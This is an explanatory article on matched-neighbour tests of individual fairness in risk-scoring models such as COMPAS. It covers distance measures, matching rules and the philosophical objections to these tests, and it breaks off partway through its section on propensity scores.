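# Matched-neighbour tests of individual fairness: do similar people of different races get the same prediction?

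## What is individual fairness, and what does a matched-neighbour test check?

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar predictions. Computer scientists defined this requirement mathematically in 2011 and have had trouble checking it since. A matched-neighbour test is a statistical check based on this idea, for predictive models that classify people, for instance as likely or unlikely to reoffend or as good or bad credit risks. The analyst pairs each person with the most similar person of another race, compares the model's predictions for the two, and tests whether the differences across all the pairs favour one race more than chance would explain.

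*Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, featured two young men from Florida who faced drug charges early in 2013: Bernard Parker, who is Black, and Dylan Fugett, who is white. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It runs from 1, the lowest risk, to 10, the highest, according to the course notes *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*. Parker was charged with felony possession with intent to sell after police found an ounce of marijuana in his car. The only past offence that Pacific Standard's *What Algorithmic Injustice Looks Like in Real Life* lists for him is a 2011 arrest for running from police and throwing away a bag that officers suspected of holding cocaine. Fugett was charged with a cocaine felony and two misdemeanours, and he had a 2010 felony charge for attempted burglary, according to FlaglerLive, which republished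 the investigation. COMPAS gave Parker a 10 and Fugett a 3.

A prediction is the model's output about a person. It may be a score, such as Parker's and Fugett's numbers or a probability between 0 and 1, or a yes-or-no decision made by comparing the score with a threshold. If a court treated everyone scoring 5 or above as high risk, Parker and Fugett would get different decisions, and the same is true of any threshold from 4 to 10. The covariates are the recorded characteristics, other than race, that the analyst uses to judge similarity. Here they are age, the current charge and earlier charges.

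It is debatable how similar the two men were. Their offences differed: cocaine versus marijuana, and attempted burglary versus fleeing from police. Journalists also chose the pair because it was striking. Police later caught Fugett with drugs three more times, while Parker had no further offences, but individual fairness compares predictions only with each other, not with later outcomes. One pair provides little evidence, and thousands of pairs chosen by a fixed rule might provide more.

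### Equal rates and similar people

Most fairness checks compare groups. The simplest form of group fairness, statistical parity, requires the same rate of favourable predictions in each group. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) tested this and some twenty other definitions on a model that predicts good or bad credit for applicants in a German dataset of 1,000 people. They compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The model failed statistical parity because it predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. When they held loan amount, credit history, employment and age fixed, the rates were 46% for men and 49% for women, a small gap in favour of women.

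Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) imagine a bank that lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups get loans at the same rate, but a purple applicant with large savings has a 30% chance of a loan that a green applicant with the same savings is certain to get. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe a malicious version, in which a firm meets its quota by deliberately selecting unqualified members of a minority, then cites their poor results as a reason to avoid the group.

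Their alternative is a condition on pairs of people. With a multiplier L that later writers often include, it reads:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here x and y are any two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them, which is zero when they are identical on everything that matters for the task. M(x) is the model's prediction for x, written as probabilities over the possible outcomes, and D measures how far apart two predictions are. L is the largest difference in prediction allowed per unit of distance. Dwork and colleagues state the condition without L, which is equivalent to setting L to 1. Rescaling d changes L, so the value of L is meaningful only once the units of distance are fixed.

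Suppose two defendants are 0.1 apart and a model gives them probabilities of reoffending of 0.40 and 0.62. For a yes-or-no outcome, D is the difference between the probabilities, 0.22. With L = 1, the condition allows a difference of at most 0.1, so the model violates it. The model would also violate it with L = 2, which allows 0.2, but the pair would meet the condition with L = 3, which allows 0.3.

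If the model makes deterministic yes-or-no decisions, D can only be 0 or 1, so two nearly identical people just either side of the threshold get predictions that are as far apart as possible. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by letting the model randomise, so that the chance of a favourable outcome rises gradually with the covariates. The condition also does not require accuracy. A model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies it, which is why they search for the most useful model among those that meet it.

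Individual fairness does not guarantee equal rates across groups. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and creditworthiness splits everyone into two clusters. Out of 100 people, the low-credit cluster contains nine of the ten minority members and nine of the ninety others. The distance between two people is 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they are not. A lender can then offer its better terms only to the high-credit cluster, reaching 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority, without violating individual fairness for any pair. Dwork and colleagues proved that when no distance exceeds 1, the largest gap in rates that individual fairness permits equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the least average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the other. In this example it is 0.8, the same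 as the gap the lender produced.

### From a condition on all pairs to a narrower question

Nobody can check the condition in full, because it covers every pair of people the model might assess, including pairs of the same race. A computer can compare all 499,500 pairs in a dataset of 1,000 applicants, but the condition also covers people who are not in the dataset, and Verma and Rubin judge it impractical to generate them all.

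The distance is the harder problem, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying it "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect it to come from outside the firm that uses the model, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organisation. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* that individual fairness sees limited use in practice because such a distance is hard to define.

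Verma and Rubin's tests of a single credit model show how much the result depends on the choice of distance. They first set the distance at 0 for applicants who match on everything except gender and at 1 for all others, and found violations for 8.8% of applicants. Then they measured distance by age alone, dividing the difference in years by 56, the largest in the data, and compared each applicant with artificial copies who differed only in age. No applicant's prediction violated the condition at a difference of five years, but 0.5% did at ten years and 6.7% at twenty-five. The age comparison could leave gender out because the condition itself makes no reference to race or gender. Two white men whom a model treats inconsistently violate it as much as a mixed pair does.

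A matched-neighbour test drops most of this. The analyst looks only at pairs that cross the racial line, keeps only the closest ones, and asks whether the members of one race tend to come off worse. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, ran the procedure on models that forecast reoffending. It has four steps:

1. Predict: run the model on every person's record, preferably a version of the model that did not learn from that record.
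2. Measure distance: compute how far each person is, on the covariates, from each person of the other race.
3. Pair: join each person to the one at the smallest distance, their matched neighbour, to form a matched pair.
4. Test: take the average difference in prediction within pairs, always subtracting in the same racial order, and compare this matched gap with the gaps that arise when the race labels are swapped at random within pairs.

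With yes-or-no predictions, only pairs whose members receive different predictions, called discordant pairs, can affect the result. Suppose 200 of 1,000 matched pairs are discordant. If the Black member is the one predicted to reoffend in 130 of them and the white member in 70, the predictions lean against Black people by a margin that 200 tosses of a fair coin would almost never produce. If the split is 100 to 100, the test finds no lean against either group.

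In that even split, 200 pairs of similar people received opposite predictions, and if the distances are small, every one of those pairs breaks the Dwork condition. Galhotra and colleagues raised the same objection to group rates, pointing out that a model can score zero if it discriminates one way in some cases and the opposite way in others. The test can also report a difference when no pair breaks the condition. Suppose the members of each pair are 0.1 apart and the Black member's predicted risk is always 0.03 higher. With L = 1, every pair meets the condition, yet given enough pairs the test will report a difference with great confidence. Joshi presents the test under the heading "fairness through awareness", Verma and Rubin's name for the Dwork condition. It is better to treat it as a test for a systematic racial difference in predictions among similar people, because the result doesn't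 establish whether a model meets the condition.

### Changing only the race entry

The race-flip test is a simpler way to compare similar people. The tester changes the race entry in one person's record, leaves everything else the same, and sees whether the prediction changes. Galhotra and colleagues introduced the underlying definition as "causal discrimination", and Verma and Rubin list it under that name beside fairness through awareness. A model passes if changing race never changes its output, and the share of records for which the output changes measures how badly it fails. The tester doesn't need a distance measure, because the two records differ only in race, and doesn't need to know who actually reoffended or repaid.

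Verma and Rubin's 8.8% is the result of such a test, with gender in place of race. When they retrained the model without the gender entry and repeated the test, no predictions changed. None could have, because a model that never receives the gender entry must give the same output when the entry changes, whatever else it has learned from. The result is therefore not evidence, as they took it to be, that no other characteristic was standing in for gender. A lender could drop race from its model, rely heavily on postcodes in a segregated city, and still pass a race-flip test perfectly.

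A matched-neighbour test compares two real people, so it can find a difference in predictions even when the model has no race entry to change. A difference that arises from postcode may remain if the analyst leaves postcode out of the matching, but it may disappear if postcode is included, because neighbours will then tend to live in the same places. Real people are seldom identical, so some of the difference between their predictions may come from the remaining differences in their records.

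### Paired testers

The practice of comparing matched people is much older than the models. Fair housing groups have used paired testers since the 1960s, according to the US housing department's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). Two people of different races pose as equally qualified home seekers, approach the same landlord or agent, and separately record what happens. Investigators have also sent such pairs to mortgage lenders. The department's fourth national study, in 2012, used 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas.

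That study, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013), found that one tester heard about more available homes than the other in about half of the in-person rental visits. Much of that was luck, such as an agent being in a hurry or a flat having been let an hour earlier. The study therefore emphasises a net measure, the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the minority tester. For Black and white renters, the net figure was 9 percentage points. If the one-in-two rate holds for those pairs, the white tester did better in roughly 30 visits out of 100 and the Black tester in roughly 20. The matched gap for yes-or-no predictions is calculated by the same subtraction. Turner and colleagues regard their net figure as a lower bound because it also subtracts any real discrimination against white testers.

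Paired testing cannot show who would have been approved for a rental or loan because, as HUD notes, testers cannot lawfully submit false information in an application. Records of real applicants do contain those decisions, and in 2011 Thanh and colleagues applied the method to data under its legal name, situation testing. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) describes the calculation. For each member of the protected group, the analyst finds the k most similar people in each of the two groups and subtracts one group's rate of favourable decisions from the other's. If seven of ten white neighbours and four of ten Black neighbours got the loan, the difference is 0.3, and the case counts as discrimination if that is at or above a limit the analyst has set. A matched-neighbour test uses a single neighbour from the other group and assesses the set of predictions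 as a whole, not the treatment of any one person.

One objection to these comparisons is that discrimination may have shaped the traits used for matching, a problem that closer matching cannot fix. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe a woman with a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in the bank whose loan application fails. Situation testing would compare her with men who have about the same salary and savings. But if being a woman lowered her pay, she would have earned more as a man. In their worked example, that man has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and they argue that he is the proper comparison. Estimating his finances requires a causal model of how gender affects earnings, and they concede that there is no ground truth for such a model. The same objection applies to comparing Parker with Fugett. If police stop and search young Black men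 more often, part of Parker's record is an effect of race, and an analyst who matches on arrests ignores that effect.

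## Which characteristics make two people similar?

Before pairing people, an analyst has to decide which covariates to compare and how to combine them into one distance. For example, the distance between Parker and Fugett depends on how much weight the analyst gives to Fugett's attempted burglary.

### Age, sex and race

US law offers little guidance on which characteristics to match. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) trace individual fairness to judges' readings of the Constitution but know of no statute or regulation that puts it into practice. They ran an experiment to find out whether a comparison of defendants should consider race, sex and age.

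The researchers trained a model on Maryland court records to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested for a violent offence within a year. They chose 14 pairs from about 25,000 defendants, each with very similar criminal histories but one high-risk and one low-risk prediction. In ten of the pairs, the two people also differed in race, sex and age group. The 234 participants, all in the US and with a bachelor's degree, marked each of the 14 differences in prediction as fair or unfair. One group saw only the class of charge, the type of offence and the numbers of previous arrests and convictions. Three other groups saw the same facts plus race, sex or age group.

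Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that people should find it unfair when two similar defendants get opposite predictions. They would therefore count it against including race if showing race made people more willing to accept the difference. That inference is open to doubt. If people accept different predictions once they see that the defendants differ in age, age may be relevant, and a distance that leaves it out may be the faulty one.

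The results did not settle which of these readings is right. Participants called the difference fair in 54.0% of ratings when they saw criminal history alone, 55.9% when they also saw race, 54.2% with sex and 58.5% with age. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that race has no effect on such judgements. Even if every rating were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points in the share of "fair" ratings to a rise of about 7 when people see race. In every group, participants accepted opposite predictions in more than half of ratings, although the researchers had selected the people being compared as highly similar.

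The participants' optional comments were more informative. Of the 13 comments that mentioned race, 11 dismissed it and called the difference unfair. Of the 66 that mentioned age, 41 used it to defend the difference, often on the grounds that younger people are less mature and have more years left to offend.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a measure of similarity should include age and sex but not race. Their conclusion rests mainly on legal and policy arguments because the ratings were inconclusive. US courts examine official distinctions by age lightly, distinctions by sex more closely and distinctions by race most strictly. Violence also varies with age and sex. To explain why race should be left out, they imagine two defendants who differ only in race and get opposite predictions. Almost anyone would call that unfair, but a measure that includes race would count the two as less similar,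 which might make the different predictions seem justified.

A matched-neighbour test loses little by leaving race out of the distance measure. Every candidate match for a given person belongs to the other race, so a fixed penalty for differing in race would increase all the distances equally and leave the nearest candidate the same. Covariates that vary with race are harder to deal with.

### When the record carries the effects of race

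Suppose police make an arrest for two in five offences by Black men and one in five by white men. After ten offences, a Black man will typically have four arrests and a white man two. An analyst who matches on arrests will pair the Black man with a white man who also has four arrests but has probably committed twenty offences. A model that scores people by their arrests gives these two the same prediction. The matched gap is zero even though the Black man has committed half as many offences, so matching on arrests leaves out the part of the disparity that policing caused.

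If the analyst leaves arrests out and matches on age and current charge, the Black man with four arrests may be paired with the white man with two. The model gives the Black man the higher score, and the gap between matched people includes the effect of policing. But it also includes any real difference in past offending, and the model's owner can fairly reply that the two men had different records.

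Neighbourhood raises the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which community disadvantage accounted for the difference in violence between Black adolescents and others. They therefore treat the link between race and violence as a product of historical discrimination. Matching on neighbourhood would compare people who grew up with similar disadvantages, but it could hide the model's own bias, as with a lender's use of postcodes.

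No rule sets how closely a covariate may correlate with race before the analyst should drop it. Eva (2024) raises this question in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* but doesn't answer it. A sensible approach is to run the test with and without the disputed covariate and publish both gaps. If the gap appears only when arrests are left out, for example, readers can see that the disagreement is about whether to match on arrests.

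### Turning several covariates into one distance

Covariates come in different units, so the analyst cannot simply add a difference in years to a difference in arrests. One remedy is to divide each difference by the covariate's standard deviation, its typical spread in the data. The Mahalanobis distance does this and also allows for correlation:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)]

Here x and y are the lists of covariates for two people, and x − y is the list of differences between them. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each covariate varies and how far each pair of covariates rises and falls together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, puts the differences on a common scale and discounts those that usually occur together. The ᵀ turns the column of differences into a row so that the result is a single number. With two covariates the formula becomes:

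d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the two differences in standard deviations and r is the correlation.

In a hypothetical set of defendants, age has a standard deviation of 10 years and prior arrests a standard deviation of 4. Their correlation is 0.6, because older people have had longer to accumulate arrests. A Black defendant is 30 and has four prior arrests. One white candidate is 40 with eight arrests, so a = 1 and b = 1. The other is 35 with one arrest, so a = 0.5 and b = −0.75.

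| Distance from the Black defendant | Aged 40, eight arrests | Aged 35, one arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations, ignoring correlation | 1.41 | **0.90** |
| Mahalanobis, correlation 0.6 | **1.12** | 1.40 |
| Gower, ranges of 50 years and 20 arrests | 0.20 | **0.125** |

If we ignore the correlation between age and arrests, the 35-year-old is nearer to the Black defendant. The Mahalanobis distance makes the 40-year-old nearer, because older defendants in these data usually have more arrests, not fewer. This is somewhat reasonable, since the Black defendant and the 40-year-old have both had about one arrest every three years since age 18. But a judge might not accept that someone with eight arrests is the closest match for someone with four, and the formula doesn't account for which differences matter for reoffending.

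It also works badly for categories. If 1% of defendants have some characteristic, recorded as 0 or 1, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a mismatch on it counts as about ten standard deviations, more than almost any difference in age.

Gower's distance suits records that mix numbers and categories. It divides each numerical difference by the covariate's range, as Verma and Rubin did when they divided age by 56, and scores each category 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The distance is the average of these scores. It ignores correlation between covariates, so the 35-year-old is again the nearer candidate in the table. But if we add the class of charge, and the 35-year-old faces a felony while the other two face misdemeanours, the distances become 0.42 for the 35-year-old and 0.13 for the 40-year-old, which makes the 40-year-old nearer. This happens because a mismatch in charge counts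 as much as an age difference spanning the full range of ages. Analysts can change the weights, but they then have to justify the ones they choose.

### Distances learned from judgements or outcomes

Researchers can try to infer the weights from people's judgements instead of choosing them. They keep the Mahalanobis formula but replace S⁻¹ with a matrix fitted to those judgements. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, had ten people judge 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data. They saw profile cards that left out race and judged whether a risk tool should treat the two defendants similarly. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah then fitted one matrix to each set of majority votes.

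A second group of sixty people, half of them Black and half white, judged how large a difference in risk score was acceptable between defendants whom the fitted distance counted as similar. Each respondent judged defendants of their own race. The typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of 0.039, and the typical white respondent a gap of 0.063. Shah acknowledges that these figures do not establish a difference between the populations. The larger limitation for a matched-neighbour test is that nobody compared a Black defendant with a white one, so the two distances, which each work within one race, do not determine how far apart people of different races are. Shah points out that a model could meet both standards while giving everyone in one group a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1.

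People may find it easier to say which of two others is more like a given person. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) learn a distance from such answers, allowing for mistakes. In their model, the chance that an expert picks the nearer person depends on the difference between the two squared distances. If the squared distances are 2 and 1, the expert picks the nearer person 73% of the time. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, the learned distance approaches the true distance as the number of people grows. One assumption is that a true distance exists and that experts depart from it only at random.

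Another approach matches people on a single estimate of risk. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, calculate a "fair-risk" score:

r = Pr(ŷ = 1 | x_f)

People can be matched on a risk score, which is the probability of a positive prediction, ŷ = 1, given only x_f, a small set of covariates the analyst regards as fair. The analyst estimates this score with a simple model, then pairs each member of the smaller racial group with the member of the larger group whose score is closest. The technique resembles propensity score matching, but propensity scores estimate a person's race rather than their risk.

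A risk score weights covariates by how much they help to predict the outcome, unlike the Mahalanobis and Gower distances. But people can get the same score for different reasons. If the score used age and arrests, a young man with one arrest could get the same score as an older man with six. For COMPAS, Rahman and colleagues used the number of prior offences as the only fair covariate, so a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old with two prior offences each are a perfect match. The policing problem also applies to their choice. The article lists disproportionate law enforcement among the barriers that harm marginalised communities, yet treats prior offences as relatively fair.

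### Does the distance already assume what is fair?

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that this difficulty is built into individual fairness. He describes two universities that use race in admissions. One has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, who do better there because the campus is hostile to Black students. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so it might treat a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar. Each university can find a distance under which it treats similar people similarly. Distinguishing the two cases requires a moral judgement that individual fairness does not supply. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness, though it may still be a useful tool.

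The best reply accepts most of this. Once people have settled the moral questions, they can encode their answers in a distance and apply it consistently to thousands of cases, exposing violations that nobody would find by hand. Fleisher calls this reply promising. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) describes the choice of distance as an intended feature of individual fairness, but warns that without substantive limits on that choice, the requirement becomes "very permissive, or almost empty". With enough covariates, no two people are close, so the requirement allows almost any difference in treatment.

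Fleisher has two further objections. One is that human judges may share biases, which averaging more answers will not remove. This applies directly to the method of Olson and colleagues, which assumes that errors are random. The other is that some values cannot be traded against each other. For example, an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. It still cannot choose after Claire raises her test score by 20 points. Fleisher treats this indecision as a distance of nearly zero between Bridget and both versions of Claire. The two versions of Claire should then be nearly identical, yet the committee clearly prefers the one with the higher score. This argument is weaker than the others, since a committee may be unable to rank two applicants precisely because they are so different.

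Eva argues that there is no principled way to choose the distance that measures how similar two people are. If a second model selects the covariates that best predict the outcome, as a fair-risk score might, someone has to check that model for fairness too. Several models may also predict equally well while relying on different covariates, so they would produce different distances. Letting people choose how they are compared doesn't help, since someone might choose a distance that hides their own unfair treatment.

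Eva instead proposes a group criterion called base rate tracking. The difference between two groups' average risk scores should equal the difference between the rates at which their members have the predicted outcome. If 50% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants reoffend, the average scores should differ by 0.10. This criterion doesn't require a measure of distance between individuals. Eva concedes that it can miss some abuses, such as a lender favouring a minority's least qualified applicants to give the group a bad record. Other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would often catch these abuses.

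The best answer to Eva is a simple case of open discrimination. Suppose Black and white defendants have the same mix of ages and records but reoffend at rates of 50% and 40%, and a model adds 0.10 to the score of every Black defendant. The model satisfies base rate tracking exactly, because the groups' average scores differ by as much as their reoffending rates. Yet any two defendants of different races with the same age and record get scores 0.10 apart, so the matched gap is 0.10. A test for equal false positive rates would probably expose this model too. But a model that treats people with the same record identically can also fail that test if the two groups' records differ.

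Eva accepts that base rate tracking can miss open discrimination when the groups' base rates differ, but replies that individual fairness does no better if its distance measure relies on proxies for race. That is a good reason to choose the covariates carefully and declare them in advance. Base rates also rely on a proxy, because court data usually record rearrests rather than offences. Eva answers that these criteria test the algorithm and not how its data were produced, but a defender of matching on arrests could say the same.

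Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two do not fundamentally conflict, so it may be unnecessary to choose between them. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues hold in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. Individual comparisons therefore have a practical advantage, because a court can examine evidence such as two similar people with very different scores.

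### Adjusting the comparator for the effects of race

All the distances so far match a person with someone whose current covariates are the same. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, call this match a *ceteris paribus* (all else equal) comparator. They propose an alternative, the *mutatis mutandis* comparator, whose covariates are those the original person would have had without the effects of race or gender.

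The better-paid man in their loan example is a comparator of this kind. In another example, a university refuses tenure to Clara, a mother with 12 publications, and to Mike, who also has 12. Research on academic careers finds that motherhood reduces women's output more than fatherhood reduces men's. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by six papers, her adjusted comparator is Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure.

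The idea responds to the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that race shapes so much of a person's life that people of different races with identical records differ in more than race. Kohler-Hausmann therefore objects to any attempt to isolate the effect of race. Álvarez and Ruggieri still try to isolate it, but they change whom they compare each person with. They do not claim that their comparison is always better, and they accept that any distance measure involves a judgement about what equality requires.

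They illustrated the difference with records of 21,790 law school applicants. Their causal model estimates that being non-white lowers the admission test score by 4.64 points and the undergraduate grade average by 0.22. After adjustment, a non-white applicant with a test score of 36 and an average of 3.2 is therefore compared with a white applicant with about 40.6 and 3.4. They then applied an invented admissions rule that used only these two numbers and counted the non-white applicants who appeared to suffer discrimination. Using groups of 50 neighbours, they flagged 61 applicants when they held scores and grades equal and 337 when they adjusted them. The adjustment made little difference for gender, raising the number of women flagged from 229 to 253.

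The invented rule does not use race, and two applicants with identical numbers always get the same decision. The 61 cases can therefore arise only because neighbours' numbers were similar but not identical. Most of the additional cases reflect differences that existed before anyone applied. Whether an admissions office should answer for those differences depends on its responsibilities, which can't be determined from the data. Álvarez and Ruggieri think the adjusted comparator fits European law, which they read as aiming both to treat like cases alike and to change unequal conditions.

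Rahman and colleagues offer a cruder version of their method that needs no causal model. It shifts one group's fair-risk scores by a constant so that the two group averages are equal, then matches people on the shifted scores. An analyst can make a similar adjustment by accident by including race as a covariate in the Mahalanobis distance, because the formula then subtracts the difference between the group averages before comparing people. Suppose Black defendants average two more arrests than white defendants, and arrests are the only other covariate. The nearest neighbour of a Black defendant with five arrests is then a white defendant with three. The adjustment subtracts two arrests for every Black defendant, including one who grew up where the police rarely arrested anybody.

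## How is each person paired with a neighbour of another race?

Once the analyst has chosen a distance, pairing means finding the nearest person of another race. The analyst must also decide whose neighbours to look for, whether one person can be the neighbour of several others, and how far away a neighbour can be. These decisions can change the size of the matched gap, and even which group it appears to favour.

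### Why the neighbour must come from the other group

A popular measure of individual fairness, called consistency, uses neighbours of any race. It compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for their k nearest neighbours:

C = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − f̄ₖ(xᵢ)|

Here n is the number of people, f(xᵢ) is the prediction for person i, and f̄ₖ(xᵢ) is the average prediction for that person's k nearest neighbours. If a lender refuses someone but accepts four of their five neighbours, the difference for that person is 0.8. A consistency of 1 means everyone's prediction equals their neighbours' average.

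*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* gives an example of how this can go wrong. All the Black residents of a city live in one district and all the white residents in another. A lender refuses everyone in the Black district and accepts everyone in the white one. If address is the only covariate, each person's nearest neighbours live in the same district and get the same decision, so consistency is a perfect 1 even though the gap in acceptance rates is 100 percentage points. Consistency falls only if k is so large that the neighbours include people from the other district.

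If each neighbour must be of another race, every pair gets opposite decisions and the matched gap is also 100 points. The gap counts against the lender only if address is not a legitimate basis for lending. If address is legitimate, the city contains no comparable people of different races, so the test cannot be run.

Researchers still train models using neighbours of any race. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, measure consistency over five neighbours. They acknowledge Waller and colleagues' criticism that averaging can hide unfairness to individuals, but keep the measure because it is simple. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, penalise a model during training when its prediction for a person differs from a weighted average of the neighbours' predictions. Before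 measuring distance, they remove the main directions in which the racial groups' average records differ. This should bring people of different races closer, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has a neighbour of another race.

Zhao and Ng accept that a model can be very consistent locally and still produce systematic disparities between groups. They also point out that differences between neighbours' predictions can cancel when averaged. For example, a person with a predicted risk of 0.5 and two neighbours at 0.3 and 0.7 shows no inconsistency, although each neighbour's prediction differs from theirs by 0.2.

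### Which group to start from

A search that starts from Black people finds the nearest white person for each of them, so the matched gap is an average over Black people of how their predictions compare with those of similar white people. A search that starts from white people gives an average over white people. Similarly, Stuart (2010) explains in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* that nearest-neighbour matching in studies of medical treatments nearly always estimates the effect on the treated group, because each treated patient gets a match and the unused controls drop out.

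The two averages can differ when the model's bias varies from person to person. Suppose a model adds 10 points to the predicted risk of Black defendants under 25 and treats everyone else alike. If 60% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants are under 25, and everyone has a perfect match, the average gap is 6 points when the search starts from Black defendants and 3 points when it starts from white defendants. Both figures are correct, but the 6-point figure is the relevant one for a complaint about how a model treats Black defendants. Joshi searched in both directions.

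The sizes of the groups also matter. One set of intensive-care records contains 990 Black patients and 9,254 white patients. There are about nine possible white neighbours for each Black patient, so if the search starts from the white patients, most of them must share a Black neighbour or go unmatched.

### Six people and six sets of pairs

Matching "with replacement" lets the same person be the neighbour of several others, while matching "without replacement" removes people from the pool once they have a partner. Reusing people usually gives closer matches, but the result may depend on a few people who are matched many times.

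In this example, three Black defendants aged 22, 30 and 41 and three white defendants aged 27, 34 and 60 have identical criminal records. The model ignores race and predicts a risk of 90% minus one percentage point for each year of age. Two people of the same age get the same prediction, so an ideal comparison would find no gap. The table lists the pairs that different pairing rules produce, with the Black defendant's age first. A positive gap means higher predicted risk for the Black defendants.

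| Rule | Pairs, by age | Average age difference | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white, reuse allowed | 22–27, 30–27, 41–34 | 5.0 years | −1.7 points |
| White to Black, reuse allowed | 30–27, 30–34, 41–60 | 8.7 years | +6.7 points |
| No reuse, closest pair first | 30–27, 41–34, 22–60 | 16.0 years | +9.3 points |
| No reuse, smallest total distance | 22–27, 30–34, 41–60 | 9.3 years | +9.3 points |
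| No reuse, closest pair first, 10-year limit | 30–27, 41–34 | 5.0 years | −5.0 points |
| No reuse, smallest total distance, 10-year limit | 22–27, 30–34 | 4.5 years | +4.5 points |

The gap ranges from 5 points against the white defendants to 9.3 points against the Black defendants, and it comes entirely from age differences within the pairs.

The two rules without reuse or a distance limit produce different pairs but the same gap. When two groups are the same size and everyone has exactly one partner, the matched gap equals the difference between the groups' average predictions, here 59% minus 49.7%, however people are paired. This kind of matching therefore doesn't make the gap fairer. Matching without reuse helps only if it can leave some people out, either because one group is larger or because the analyst sets a distance limit.

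### Assigning partners

"Closest pair first" is a greedy rule: it makes the best available match and never revises it. Pairing the 30-year-old with the 27-year-old eventually forces the 22-year-old to pair with the 60-year-old. Optimal matching minimises the total distance across all pairs, which gives the 22-year-old a partner aged 27 and leaves the others little worse off. Stuart cites research finding that the two methods select about the same comparison group, but that optimal matching assigns partners within it better. Stuart therefore considers greedy matching adequate for balancing groups and suggests optimal matching when the pairs themselves matter, as they do here. Optimal matching remains rare, however. In the literature search for *Greedy caliper propensity score matching can yield variable estimates*, only one of the 72 articles that named their algorithm used it.

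The results of greedy matching also depend on the order in which people get their partners. Some programs choose the order at random, starting from a number called a seed. In simulations, *Greedy caliper propensity score matching can yield variable estimates* repeated the matching 1,000 times with different seeds and measured the result as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference between the groups. With 500 people, the estimates ranged from 0.53 to 10.00, and the middle half fell between 1.11 and 1.67. They varied less when the program took the nearest candidate within the distance limit. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* warns that an analyst could try seeds until one gives the answer they want. Fixing the order prevents this. If candidates can be reused, the order doesn't matter, because no match uses up a candidate, but p-values become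 harder to calculate.

Stuart recommends choosing matches without looking at the outcomes. In a matched-neighbour test, this means settling the pairs before seeing the predictions. The analyst can then try several matching rules and keep the one that gives the most similar groups, but can't choose a rule based on the gap in predictions it produces.

### Distance limits and exact matches

The maximum distance allowed within a pair is called a caliper. In the six-person example, a caliper of 10 years rules out the match between the 22-year-old and the 60-year-old. But optimal matching with this caliper leaves the 41-year-old Black defendant without a partner, so the gap does not measure how the model treats people like him. A caliper wide enough to include him would pair him with someone 19 years older.

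Exact matching, the strictest option, pairs only people who are identical on the chosen covariates, so it soon runs out of matches. In a 1947 study that Stuart describes, groups of 671 and 523 people yielded 23 pairs that matched on six categorical covariates. Analysts can make exact matching easier by using broader categories, such as age bands instead of age in years.

An analyst can also require exact matches on one or two covariates and use a distance for the rest. For example, the analyst might match each person charged with a felony only to others charged with felonies, choosing the nearest by age and arrests. This avoids deciding how many years' difference in age should count as much as a mismatch in charge, which was a problem with Gower's distance. But it treats the charge as more important than everything else combined, and the analyst should be prepared to defend that.

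### Propensity scores

With many covariates, almost nobody has a close neighbour on all of them. Stuart reports that the Mahalanobis distance works well with fewer than about eight covariates and less well with many. Medical researchers often match on a propensity score instead, which reduces all the covariates to one number. In medicine it is the estimated probability that a patient receives a treatment. In a matched-neighbour test it is the estimated probability that a person belongs to a given racial group:

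e(x) = Pr(Black | x)

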